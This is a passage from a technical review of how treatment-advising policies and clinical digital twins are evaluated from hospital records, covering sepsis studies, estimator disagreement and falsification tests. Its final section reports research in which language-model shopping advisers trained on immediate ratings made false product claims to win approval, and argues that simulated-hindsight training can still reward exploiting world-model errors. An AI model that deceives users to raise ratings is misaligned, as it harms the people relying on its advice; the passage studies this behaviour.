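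Researchers could add confounding to an environment, for example by letting the simulated doctor see how severe each case is and then deleting severity from the records, as in the two-worlds example. This would show how quickly an estimator's errors grow as the hidden factor becomes stronger. But because the researchers would choose the factor's strength, the result wouldn't show how strong it is in a real hospital.

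These environments also rarely simulate people who react to advice. The simulated user of the walking app does respond to reminders, but by a fixed formula. A real user might start ignoring them, and a real doctor might follow advice only when it confirms what the doctor already thinks.

The choice of policies can also make the test easier. Many of DOPE's robot policies are snapshots taken during training, ranging from almost random to expert. Distinguishing a robot that falls over from one that walks is easier than ranking two competent advisers. In the sepsis test, importance weighting achieved its fairly high rank correlation largely by separating policies with positive values from those with negative ones.

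In most of these comparisons, researchers scored policies trained without the simulator under test. In the sepsis study, for example, the 96 policies came from a different learning method and a separate set of records. Training an adviser inside the simulator would favor actions that the simulator scores too highly, so a simulator with a rank correlation of 0.9 on the 96 policies could still badly overrate that adviser.

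## Studies of treatment advisers built on hospital records

Sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, is a recurring test case for treatment advisers trained on hospital records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) explains that doctors treat it through a series of decisions, the stakes are high, and large sets of records are available. But the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly contain, so confounding is a serious risk. Researchers also can't run a new policy to find its true value, as they could in the artificial environments of the previous section.

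### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski et al., 2018) trained an adviser to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The adviser did better than the doctors when scored by importance weighting of real outcomes.

In the same year, Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that such estimates are unstable when an adviser's choices differ a lot from the doctors'.

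Critics also argued that a policy of withholding treatment can receive a misleadingly high estimate, because the only patients who match the policy are those who went untreated throughout their stay, most of whom never needed treatment.

In an invented example, half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, but the records don't show which. At each of three decisions, doctors withhold treatment from 90% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones. After three decisions, 73% of the mild cases and 3% of the severe ones have had no treatment, so 96% of the untreated patients are mild. If 95% of mild and 40% of severe patients survive untreated, the weighted estimate of survival under "never treat" is 93%, but the true figure is 67.5%. If 95% of mild and 70% of severe patients survive under the doctors' care, overall survival is 82.5%, so the estimate wrongly ranks never treating anyone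 above what the doctors did.

The choice of estimator matters too. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) rescored the AI Clinician on 725 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The figures are in units of reward and are comparable only within the same row.

| Estimator | Doctors | AI Clinician |
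|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 5.06 | 5.98 |
| Importance weighting of whole stays | 5.27 | 9.94 |
| Importance weighting decision by decision | 10.82 | 9.88 |

The AI Clinician looks almost twice as good as the doctors by one estimator, slightly better by another and slightly worse by the third. Wu and colleagues also checked its advice against simple safety rules. It recommended a high dose of vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high in 2.34% of cases, while doctors gave one in 0.19%. This check uses only the patient's condition and the recommended dose, so it doesn't require knowing how the patient would have fared.

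### EHR-MPC

*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent example. It describes a system that scores each treatment option in a simulator before recommending one. The researchers trained the simulator on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals and evaluated treatment policies on the 4,129 with a sepsis diagnosis.

The simulator, which they call a digital twin, works like a language model. Each patient's record becomes a sequence of tokens, which stand for events such as a heart rate within a certain range, a lactate result, a dose of hydrocortisone or the passing of four hours. The model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. To choose a treatment, the system goes through four steps:

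1. It inserts tokens for one option into the patient's record. The options are vasopressors, antibiotics, steroids or none of these.
2. The twin generates further tokens until 24 hours have passed in the simulation.
3. A small additional network uses the twin's internal state at that point to predict either the patient's risk of death or the change in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure.
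4. The planner recommends the option with the best prediction, then repeats the process when new data arrive.

Engineers call this kind of repeated planning *model predictive control*, the "MPC" in the name. It lets doctors change the goal, for example from preventing death to protecting organs, without retraining the twin.

In the implementation, the twin always generates the most likely next token, so each option gets a single simulated day instead of an average over many. That day may leave out complications that affect only a minority of patients.

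The twin predicts mortality well. In about 94% of pairs of held-out patients where one died and the other survived, the mortality network gave the higher risk to the patient who died. When predicting individual tokens, the twin's top prediction was right 55% of the time for medications, but only 27% of the time for laboratory results, vital signs and orders. Pickard and colleagues attribute this gap to doctors giving the same drugs repeatedly while measurements fluctuate. The twin is therefore better at predicting what doctors will do next than how patients' measurements will change, but scoring advice depends on predicting those changes.

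The researchers compared the planner with the doctors and with a Q-network, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each option directly. Under importance weighting, the planner and the Q-network scored about the same, and both scored higher than the doctors. When the researchers instead ran the policies inside the twin, the planner scored higher than the Q-network, unsurprisingly, because it chooses whatever the twin scores highest.

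The two evaluations are also less independent than they look, because the researchers used the twin's internal representations to estimate the doctors' probabilities of choosing each option, which they needed for the weights. In the weighted evaluation, they scored a softened version of the planner, which chooses at random but favours options with better predictions. The planner itself always takes the option with the best prediction. The softened version may be easier to score because its choices may be closer to the doctors'.

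### The dose test

To test whether the twin responds to drugs, Pickard and colleagues inserted between 1 and 20 tokens for the same drug into the records of patients with severe organ failure, as if doctors had given a higher dose. They then simulated the next 24 hours and predicted the risk of death.

| Tokens inserted | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
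| Vasopressors | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Antibiotics | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

With steroids, predicted mortality fell from 0.38 to 0.12. It was higher at 4 tokens than at 1, and almost all of the fall came after 10, although the paper describes the decrease as consistent and monotonic.

If a drop from 38% to 12% were real, a trial with 100 patients in each group would detect it about 99 times in 100. Yet Pickard and colleagues point out that after more than 60 randomized trials, doctors still disagree about who should get steroids, when and how much. Those trials mostly tested steroids against no steroids, not 20 doses against one, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the simulated benefit isn't real.

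The way the records were created could explain this. A patient has to stay alive to receive 20 doses, so a model trained to predict the next token could easily learn that long runs of steroid tokens go with survival. Patients who take steroids for many days may also have a different illness from those who get a single dose in an emergency. And 20 identical tokens inserted together may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the prediction is an extrapolation.

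The vasopressor results also point to confounding. Predicted mortality rose from 0.49 to 0.73 as the number of tokens went from 1 to 10. Doctors give more of these drugs to patients whose blood pressure is failing, so high doses are associated with death in the records even if the drugs help. The later fall to 0.52 has no obvious medical explanation.

Pickard and colleagues conclude that the twin is accurate enough and sensitive enough to drugs to support planning. But the dose test shows only that the twin reacts to drug tokens. They could have tested whether it reacts correctly by simulating the patients in one of the steroid trials, with and without the drug, and comparing the difference in deaths with the trial's result.

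They do compare the planner's advice with the trials more loosely. When the goal is to reduce deaths, the planner recommends more steroids than doctors give, while the Q-network recommends fewer. They count this in the planner's favour because a 2025 review of the trials found that steroids probably reduce deaths from sepsis. This is some evidence for the planner, since the trials are independent of the hospital records. But the planner recommends steroids because the twin predicts fewer deaths with them, and it would give the same advice if the twin greatly exaggerated the benefit. Agreement on the direction of an average effect also doesn't show that the planner recommends steroids for the right patients.

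### Planning on one checkpoint and scoring on another

A planner could do well in the twin by exploiting the twin's errors. To guard against this, Pickard and colleagues used two *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The planner chose treatments using a copy from 40% of the way through training, and they scored the results with a later copy. The planner still beat the doctors' policy. Its advantage shrank only a little, though more when the goal was to reduce deaths than when it was to improve the SOFA score.

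The check can detect errors that disappear with further training, such as an early copy of the model overrating a drug because it was trained on too few examples. But both copies come from the same training run on the same records, so anything misleading in those records can affect both. The paper's conclusion that the check rules out the concern that the planner is merely exploiting a shared model is therefore too strong.

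Suppose steroids have no effect, but the records make them appear to save 10 patients in 100. The early copy has learned a false benefit of 6 patients in 100, and the later copy has learned the full 10. The planner recommends steroids based on the early copy, and the later copy gives that advice an even higher score, so the advice passes the check although it helps nobody.

The limitations that Pickard and colleagues list support this objection. They state that the reasons for treatment confound their data, that training doesn't guarantee a correct model of how patients respond, and that simulated patients may be unreliable under treatments that are rare in the records. They call the twin's fidelity the main limitation.

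Their data would allow a harder test, in which a planner trained on one hospital's records is scored in a simulator fitted to another's. They found that doctors' choices varied more between hospitals than either computer policy did. If one hospital reserves steroids for the sickest patients and another gives them more freely, the confounding differs between the two, so a planner that relied on a false benefit learned at one might lose its advantage in the other's simulator. The test would still miss confounding caused by habits common to all eight hospitals.

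### Other clinical world models

Several other 2026 systems learn to simulate patients from hospital records. Liu and colleagues describe simulating patients and estimating treatment effects as partly separate lines of research. Consistent with this, researchers mostly check the simulators by comparing their forecasts with what happened to patients under the treatment they received.

Wu and colleagues trained a language model called SepsisAgent to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Before choosing, it can propose several doses and get a learned world model's predictions of how the patient will respond. Training included reinforcement learning inside the world model, which rewarded survival and improving measurements and penalized breaking treatment guidelines.

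They checked the world model against the next recorded measurements, the use of ventilators and deaths within 90 days. About 80% of the time, it gave a patient who died a higher predicted risk of death than one who survived. These checks all test forecasts of what happened under the treatment patients received. They scored the agent's advice on the 725 stays with the same three estimators as the AI Clinician, and it got 10.01, 11.14 and 23.40, each about twice the doctors' score. Scoring on held-out records is better than scoring inside the simulator that trained the agent, because errors peculiar to that simulator don't directly raise the score, but it doesn't remove confounding, since the simulator and the estimators both depend on records of the same doctors' choices.

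SepsisAgent also gave extreme doses less often than the doctors did. This result is more convincing than the agent's high adherence to guidelines, because training rewarded adherence but never used the rules about extreme doses.

The study also shows that a more accurate world model doesn't always produce an agent with better scores. The researchers tried four designs for the world model, and one was the most accurate on every forecasting measure. The agent trained with it scored highest on two estimators but lowest on the third. Giving other language models access to the simulator without training had mixed results. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the doubly robust estimate fell from 8.17 to 4.05, while the estimate from importance weighting of whole stays rose from 9.09 to 10.01.

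Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, trained language models on about 110,000 hospital stays to predict test results from the patient's history and treatments, then tested them on 579 other stays. When the largest model was given the real history up to each point, 81% of its numerical predictions were within 25% of the recorded value. This fell to 72% when it had to simulate a whole stay using its own earlier predictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was not trained on these records, fell from 79% to 67%, so training made long simulations more stable.

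The model receives the real treatments throughout, so the test covers only treatments that patients got. It also receives diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. An adviser wouldn't have this information when a patient arrives, so accuracy in real use could be lower. The training that Mu and colleagues call "causal" teaches the model to predict events in order without access to later ones. It doesn't separate the effect of a drug from the reasons for giving it. Mu and colleagues leave the comparison of alternative treatments to future work.

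Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, simulate patients who compete for beds and staff. Their model predicted an average stay of 2.92 days, against 2.80 in the records, but overestimated how many patients would start breathing support within 14 days (44% against 30%). They then tested a rule that the records don't contain, under which staff handle urgent tasks first instead of in order of arrival. With few staff, this cut the time urgent tasks spent waiting by 15.8 hours per patient for simulated patients, and by 15.0 hours when they replayed the recorded histories of the same 128 patients through the same queue.

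This replay checks an option that was not taken. A computer can work out who would have waited for whom because the rules of the queue are known. The replay also holds each patient's illness fixed, however long the patient waits. Li and colleagues say that their model learns associations, not causal effects, and that they don't estimate how delays affect survival.

| Study | Forecasts checked against records | Check on treatments not given |
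|---|---|---|
| Pickard and colleagues | Next events, deaths, length of stay, readmission | Importance weighting, and scoring on a later checkpoint |
| Wu and colleagues | Next measurements, ventilation, deaths | Three estimators based on recorded treatment |
| Mu and colleagues | Test results over whole stays | None |
| Li and colleagues | Deaths, admissions, length of stay, organ support | None, only the effects of queue rules |

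None of the four compared a simulated treatment effect with the effect that a randomized trial measured in similar patients.

### What agreement between estimators is worth

Pickard and colleagues accept that neither importance weighting nor simulation is enough alone, but they treat agreement between the two as stronger evidence than either. Zhao is more cautious and calls agreement a diagnostic, because different estimators can share the same assumptions.

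Agreement between estimators is stronger evidence when their errors have different causes. Suppose half of all proposed advisers are better than doctors, and each estimator gives favourable estimates to all of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. After one favourable estimate, the chance that an adviser is good is 77%. A second estimator's favourable estimate raises the chance to 92% if the two estimators' errors are independent, but leaves it at 77% if the same hidden factor causes both estimators' errors.

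In the earlier two-worlds example, the fitted simulator, importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator agree exactly. All three produce estimates that treatment lowers survival, even in world 1, where it raises it.

Agreement does help to rule out other problems, because a simulator that can't represent how patients change over time, or a weighted estimate that depends on a few unusual patients, will often give a different answer from the other methods. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, and Zhao argues that researchers should report it as a result instead of choosing the estimate that favours their policy. By that standard, we can't tell from those 725 stays whether the AI Clinician is better than doctors, because its scores conflict.

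Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical adviser in six steps, each of which depends on the ones before:

1. **Formulation:** do the recorded states, actions and rewards make clinical sense?
2. **Identification:** can the records support the comparison at all?
3. **Estimation:** how well would the policy do, and how uncertain is that?
4. **Stress testing:** does the result survive plausible changes, including hidden confounding?
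5. **Prospective study:** does the adviser help in real care?
6. **Lifecycle monitoring:** does it keep helping as patients and practice change?

This is a narrative review by a single author, so the scheme is a proposal, not a finding. But the order makes sense, and it shows a gap in the sepsis studies. They offer a lot of evidence at the third step, and the two-checkpoint test belongs to the fourth, but they leave the second unresolved. Zhao says researchers should examine coverage and causal assumptions before they optimize a policy, not list them as limitations afterwards. EHR-MPC lists confounding among its limitations.

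The two papers also differ on what an adviser's distance from past practice means. EHR-MPC differed more from the doctors than the Q-network did and still scored about as well by importance weighting, which Pickard and colleagues consider an advantage when searching for better treatments. Zhao treats the distance as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment is untested. Both can be right, since a better treatment has to differ from the current one.

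Retrospective scores still help researchers decide what to test next. Researchers can use them to eliminate advisers whose recommendations have almost no support in the records, and to see which results depend on the choice of reward or estimator. The scores can't show how doctors would use the advice. A doctor may accept, change or ignore a recommendation, so the policy that affects patients combines the adviser's choices with the doctor's, and researchers can observe that combined policy only in a prospective study.

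## Tests that can show a digital twin to be wrong

Records can sometimes prove a simulator wrong, but never right. Cornish and colleagues therefore propose replacing certification with *falsification*, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper. To falsify a digital twin, a tester takes something that must be true if the twin is correct and uses the records to show that it is false. A single such failure proves that the twin is not interventionally correct and shows developers where to look for the fault.

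### Worst-case bounds

*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) derived the limits this kind of test relies on. The method uses real outcomes where they exist and assumes first the worst and then the best where they are missing.

In the earlier two-worlds example, doctors treated half the patients, and 60% of those survived. Nobody knows what share of the other half would have survived on treatment, but it must be between 0% and 100%. If doctors had treated everyone, survival would therefore have been at least 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0% = 30% and at most 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%. A twin that predicts 85% must be wrong, even if the doctors knew things that aren't in the records. A twin that predicts 60% passes the test, although the true figure is 75% in world 1 and 65% in world 2.

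In general, if a share $p$ of patients received option $a$ and their average outcome was $m$, then

$$p\,m + (1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}} \;\le\; E[Y(a)] \;\le\; p\,m + (1-p)\,y_{\text{up}},$$

where $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The width of the range is $(1-p)(y_{\text{up}} - y_{\text{lo}})$, so it depends on how often doctors chose the option and not on the number of patients. Without further assumptions, nobody can narrow it, because for each limit there is a possible world with the same records whose true average lies exactly there.

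These ranges are too wide to settle which of two options is better, because the range for the difference between them always includes zero. In the example, survival without treatment must lie between 40% and 90%, so the effect of treatment lies between 30 − 90 = −60 points and 80 − 40 = +40 points. The bounds can show that a twin greatly exaggerates a benefit, but never that an adviser recommended the worse option.

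### Following a case as it develops

The ranges get wider when treatment has several steps, because few patients receive any particular sequence. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by asking only about patients whose illness develops in a certain way.

Suppose a twin predicts survival for patients who are given a drug in each of two hours (the figures are invented). Of 1,000 patients, 900 get the drug in the first hour. After that hour, 300 of them have low blood pressure and 600 have recovered. Doctors give the drug again to 270 of those with low blood pressure, but to only 30 of those who have recovered. So 300 of the 1,000 patients received the drug in both hours, and Manski's range for survival is 70 percentage points wide.

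The tester can instead ask about patients whose blood pressure would be low after an hour on the drug. Doctors usually continued treatment in this group, which should narrow the range. But 100 patients got no drug in the first hour, so nobody knows which of them would belong to the group. Cornish and colleagues therefore check a patient's condition only up to the point where treatment departed from the sequence. This keeps all 100 in the group, which then has 400 patients, 270 of whom received the full sequence. If 200 of the 270 survived, survival for the group lies between 200/400 = 50% and (200 + 130)/400 = 82.5%. This range is 32.5 points wide, less than half the previous width.

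Keeping all 100 patients is the cautious choice. If none of them belonged, the range would narrow to 67–77%, but the records can't show that.

To get the twin's prediction for the same group, the tester starts the twin from real patients' recorded states and simulates giving the drug in both hours. The tester then averages survival over the runs in which simulated blood pressure is low after the first hour.

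In symbols, let $a_{1:t}$ be the sequence, $B$ the description of the group, and $N$ the number of steps for which a patient's real treatment followed the sequence. The width of the new range, as a share of the widest possible one, is

$$\frac{Q_{\text{up}} - Q_{\text{lo}}}{y_{\text{up}} - y_{\text{lo}}} = 1 - P\big(A_{1:t} = a_{1:t} \mid \text{the patient fits } B \text{ up to step } N\big).$$

The range is narrow when doctors nearly always gave this treatment sequence to patients whose illness followed this course. The description of the patients has to use intervals, such as blood pressure below a threshold. Cornish and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that no informative bounds exist for patients with one exact value of a continuous measurement.

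### Controlling false alarms

The bounds and the twin's average are both estimates from a limited number of cases. The test puts a margin of error on each and rejects the twin only if a gap remains between them. For an estimate from $n$ cases, the margin is

$$(y_{\text{up}} - y_{\text{lo}})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm that the tester will accept. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcome with known limits and any number of cases. Each margin is too small with a probability of at most $\alpha/2$, so the test rejects a correct twin with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

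This caution makes the test less likely to detect a real error. The twin that predicts 85% is 5 points above the highest possible value. With 1,000 patients, 1,000 simulated runs and $\alpha$ = 5%, each margin is 4.3 points, so the test would usually miss the error. With 4,000 patients and 4,000 runs, each margin shrinks to 2.1 points and the test would usually detect it.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Cornish and colleagues adjust for this with Holm's method, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one for each p-value after it. With 1,442 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/1,442, or about 0.000035. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to at most 5%. They also chose which tests to run using a separate 5% of the records, so the remaining 95% could not influence the choice.

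The guarantee requires that the recorded cases be independent draws from the same population, but no assumption about why doctors chose a treatment or how the twin works internally.

### The Pulse study

Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine on 11,677 sepsis cases from MIMIC-III, which holds records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, from 2001 to 2012. They looked at the first four hours of intensive care and divided each hour's treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They grouped the cases by sex, age and whether a measurement was above or below its median at each hour. This gave 721 combinations of a measurement, a group and a treatment sequence. For each combination they tested two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was not too low and that it was not too high, making 1,442 in total. They generated 26,115 simulated cases for these tests.

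Unlike survival, a sodium level has no natural best and worst value. The researchers therefore cut off each measurement at the 20th and 80th percentiles of similar patients in the separate 5% of records, and tested the averages of the resulting values. Moderate changes to the cut-offs made little difference to the number of rejections.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds (46 tests each) |
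|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 | 1 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 | 9 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 | 0 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 9 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 | 0 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 | 1 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 70 | 3 | 0 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 0 |

The paper's text reports rejections for ten quantities, but its tables list only these nine, with 85 rejections in total. The tenth may be arterial oxygen pressure. The researchers rejected a hypothesis about it when they used Manski's bounds, and other hypotheses about it when they calculated the margins by bootstrapping, a less strict method that raised the total number of rejections to 281.

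For each quantity in the table, the tests found evidence of error in only one direction. Pulse underestimated chloride and skin temperature, and overestimated sodium and glucose. The new bounds led to rejections in 5.9% of tests, compared with 3.2% (22 of 690) for Manski's. Some rejections occurred even where only about 30% of the group had received the full sequence.

Wrong starting values may explain many of these errors. The researchers' version of Pulse let them enter a patient's own heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but it started the other ten quantities at default values. The four quantities they could enter had 2 rejections in 560 tests, and the other ten had 83 in 882. The study doesn't separate errors caused by wrong starting values from errors in the simulated response to treatment. Errors in the response would matter more for scoring advice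 because they are less likely to cancel out when comparing treatments.

### Close to the records, and refuted

Comparing the twin's average with the average among patients who received the treatment would be simpler, but Cornish and colleagues show that this can mislead. They plotted simulated and recorded bicarbonate levels for two combinations of group and treatment. The test rejected the twin's prediction for the first hour in the combination where the levels were close, but rejected nothing in the one where they were further apart. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked almost identical, but only one led to a rejection.

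The reason is that the same gap means different things depending on how many patients received the treatment. An invented example with survival rates, leaving out margins of error, shows both outcomes:

| | Share who got the treatment | Their survival | Possible survival if all got it | Twin's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 60% | 54% to 64% | 68% | refuted |
| Group 2 | 20% | 60% | 12% to 92% | 85% | not refuted |

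In group 1, the twin's prediction is wrong even though it is only 8 points from the recorded rate, because too few patients went untreated to move the average that far. In group 2, the prediction is 25 points from the recorded rate, but the 80% of patients who went untreated might have done much better on the treatment, so the records can't show whether the twin is right or badly wrong.

### Engineering standards

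Engineers already have standards for deciding when to rely on a simulation, such as V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published for medical devices in 2018. V&V stands for *verification*, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which compares its output with reality. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model's credibility should be proportional to how heavily people rely on it as evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. Users of the standard first define the question and the model's exact role in answering it, called the *context of use*, then assess the risk and set goals for the evidence. A twin that only suggests doses for a doctor to review would need less evidence than one that sets them on its own.

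The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a risk-based framework for simulations that companies submit as evidence about a device. Lenz's (2022) commentary on the draft, which has the same title, describes nine steps and notes the agency's complaint that companies often gave no clear reason to consider a model credible for its purpose. Pathmanathan (2024), presenting the guidance on behalf of the FDA in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, describes it as a general, non-prescriptive framework and says that companies can comply by following V&V 40.

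So neither document replaces a statistical test. Cornish and colleagues see a large gap between such guidelines and a procedure someone could run on a real twin. Their test could supply some of the evidence, alongside code checks and expert review.

Pathmanathan also points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled bench tests planned in advance. In a bench test, engineers choose the conditions the device faces, so hidden reasons for a choice can't distort the comparison. Hospital records lack this protection against confounding, and a standard written with bench tests in mind may not cover the problem. Undated slides from CompBioMed, a European project on computational biomedicine, list a V&V 40 working group on using historical clinical data for comparison.

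The FDA guidance covers models built from physics or known mechanisms, such as Pulse. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, so it would not cover most of the clinical world models in the previous section.

### What a pass is worth

A learned world model that fits the records perfectly will pass the test, apart from false alarms, even if confounding has biased it. The fitted simulator in the two-worlds example falls inside both ranges, yet it gets the direction of the effect wrong in world 1. The test is therefore much better at finding faults in mechanistic simulators, whose predictions can conflict with the records, than at finding bias that a learned model has picked up from confounding in them.

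The test is also weakest on unusual advice. If doctors gave a drug to 5% of patients and 60% of those survived, survival if every patient had received it could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, so almost any prediction passes. The Pulse study tested only treatment sequences that at least one of the 583 patients in the separate sample had received. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 86% of recorded patient-hours, so the results probably provide little evidence about high vasopressor doses. An adviser optimized against Pulse could easily recommend treatments that none of the 1,442 hypotheses covered.

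Extra assumptions would narrow the ranges, but they can make the test reject a correct twin. Suppose the tester assumes that the untreated patients, if treated, would have survived at a rate within 20 percentage points of the treated patients' 60%. In the two-worlds example, the survival rate if doctors treated everyone would then be between 50% and 70%. The test would reject a twin that predicts 75%, even though 75% is correct in world 1.

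The choice of groups also limits the test, because a faulty prediction can pass if nobody tests the group in which it fails. Cornish and colleagues call their own procedure for choosing groups ad hoc, and Taufiq warns that it may not scale to records with many variables. They suggest automating the search for groups so that it concentrates on regions where earlier tests found problems.

Finally, a result applies only while patients respond to treatment as they did in the records. If the only change is that doctors give fluids more often, the correct prediction for a given dose stays the same. But if hospitals admit patients who are sicker than their charts suggest, or start using a drug that the twin doesn't represent, the same dose can lead to different outcomes. A twin that was correct for Boston patients between 2001 and 2012 could be wrong for patients today.

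## Experiments that train language-model advisers on simulated outcomes

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a shopping assistant can get a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this reward for misleading people with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which simulates the outcome before collecting the rating.

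### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

The training data come from simulated shopping trips:

1. A customer who needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, asks the adviser about three products whose features the customer can't see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model supplies the outcome, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The customer, who has now had this experience with two different stores, picks the one with the better service.

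Training then makes the adviser more likely to talk like the preferred store's chatbot. In the comparison condition, the customer picks a store without step 3.

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the world model. Each adviser learned from 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept 1,200 other scenarios for testing. They generated the products themselves, giving each one eight attributes. A product's description states that it has a feature, states that it doesn't, or leaves this unclear. The researchers also built restaurant and online-course versions, and in the published paper Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that hindsight ratings worked better than immediate ratings in all three settings. The figures below are for shopping.

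The researchers measured how well a customer really did with a simple utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ 1 & \text{if it has the feature and price doesn't matter} \\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it has the feature and price matters,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest product with the feature. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

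They used two training methods: PPO, which keeps generating new answers during training, and DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

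Utility is negative only when a customer buys a product without the required feature, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers did this. Customers gave the adviser nearly perfect ratings, but on average they would have done better to ignore it and buy nothing, which has a utility of zero. With hindsight, the average utility was positive but not far above zero.

Training also affected performance outside shopping. On a question-answering benchmark where the model has to spot made-up answers, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight.

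### What happened with real customers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two advisers, chose questions from a short menu, and read replies the adviser had generated in advance. After deciding what to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it.

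| | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Scenarios with false claims | 80% | 0% |

People gave the two advisers almost the same first ratings, so they could not tell at the time which one was misleading them. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the difference in false claims is too large to attribute to chance. If both advisers were equally truthful, a split as lopsided as eight in ten against none would occur about once in 1,400 trials.

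The outcomes in this study were the products' true attributes, not the world model's predictions, so training on simulated outcomes helped with true ones. But the researchers had told participants which feature to want, and the participants were not spending their own money.

### Are the world model's errors harmless?

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser has no incentive to manipulate them. They contrast immediate ratings of a conversation, which depend on what the user expects to happen, with hindsight ratings, which depend on what the world model predicts. The adviser can change the user's expectations by talking, but the trainer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If it does, telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution doesn't affect whether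 the simulated television has it.

This does remove the incentive to create false hopes about a given product. It doesn't remove the incentive to recommend products that the world model overrates, because the adviser still influences what the customer buys. Let $q(a \mid m)$ be the probability that a user chooses option $a$ after hearing message $m$, $u(a)$ the option's real value, and $b(a)$ the amount by which the world model overrates it. The expected score of the message is

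$$\sum_a q(a \mid m)\,\big[u(a) + b(a)\big].$$

The error $b(a)$ doesn't depend on the message $m$, as the argument requires. But the total error in the score, $\sum_a q(a \mid m)\,b(a)$, does depend on it, unless the world model overrates all the options equally or the advice doesn't affect the user's choice.

In an invented example, phone A satisfies 60% of its buyers and phone B satisfies 70%. The world model correctly predicts 70% for B but predicts 80% for A.

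| Effect of the advice | Simulated satisfaction | Real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Half buy A, half buy B | 75% | 65% |
| Everyone buys A | 80% | 60% |
| Everyone buys B | 70% | 70% |

Training would push the adviser towards A, which is ordinary simulator exploitation. It could even lead the adviser to lie again if customers who hear the facts prefer B. The adviser would then score higher by making false claims for A, and the simulated customers would never find out because their phones work well in the simulation. The method therefore rewards an adviser for agreeing with the world model, which is the same as honesty only where the world model is right.

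The paper's theorem doesn't cover this problem. It concerns the error from ending a simulation after $N$ steps. If rewards lie between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$ and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, stopping early changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}.$$

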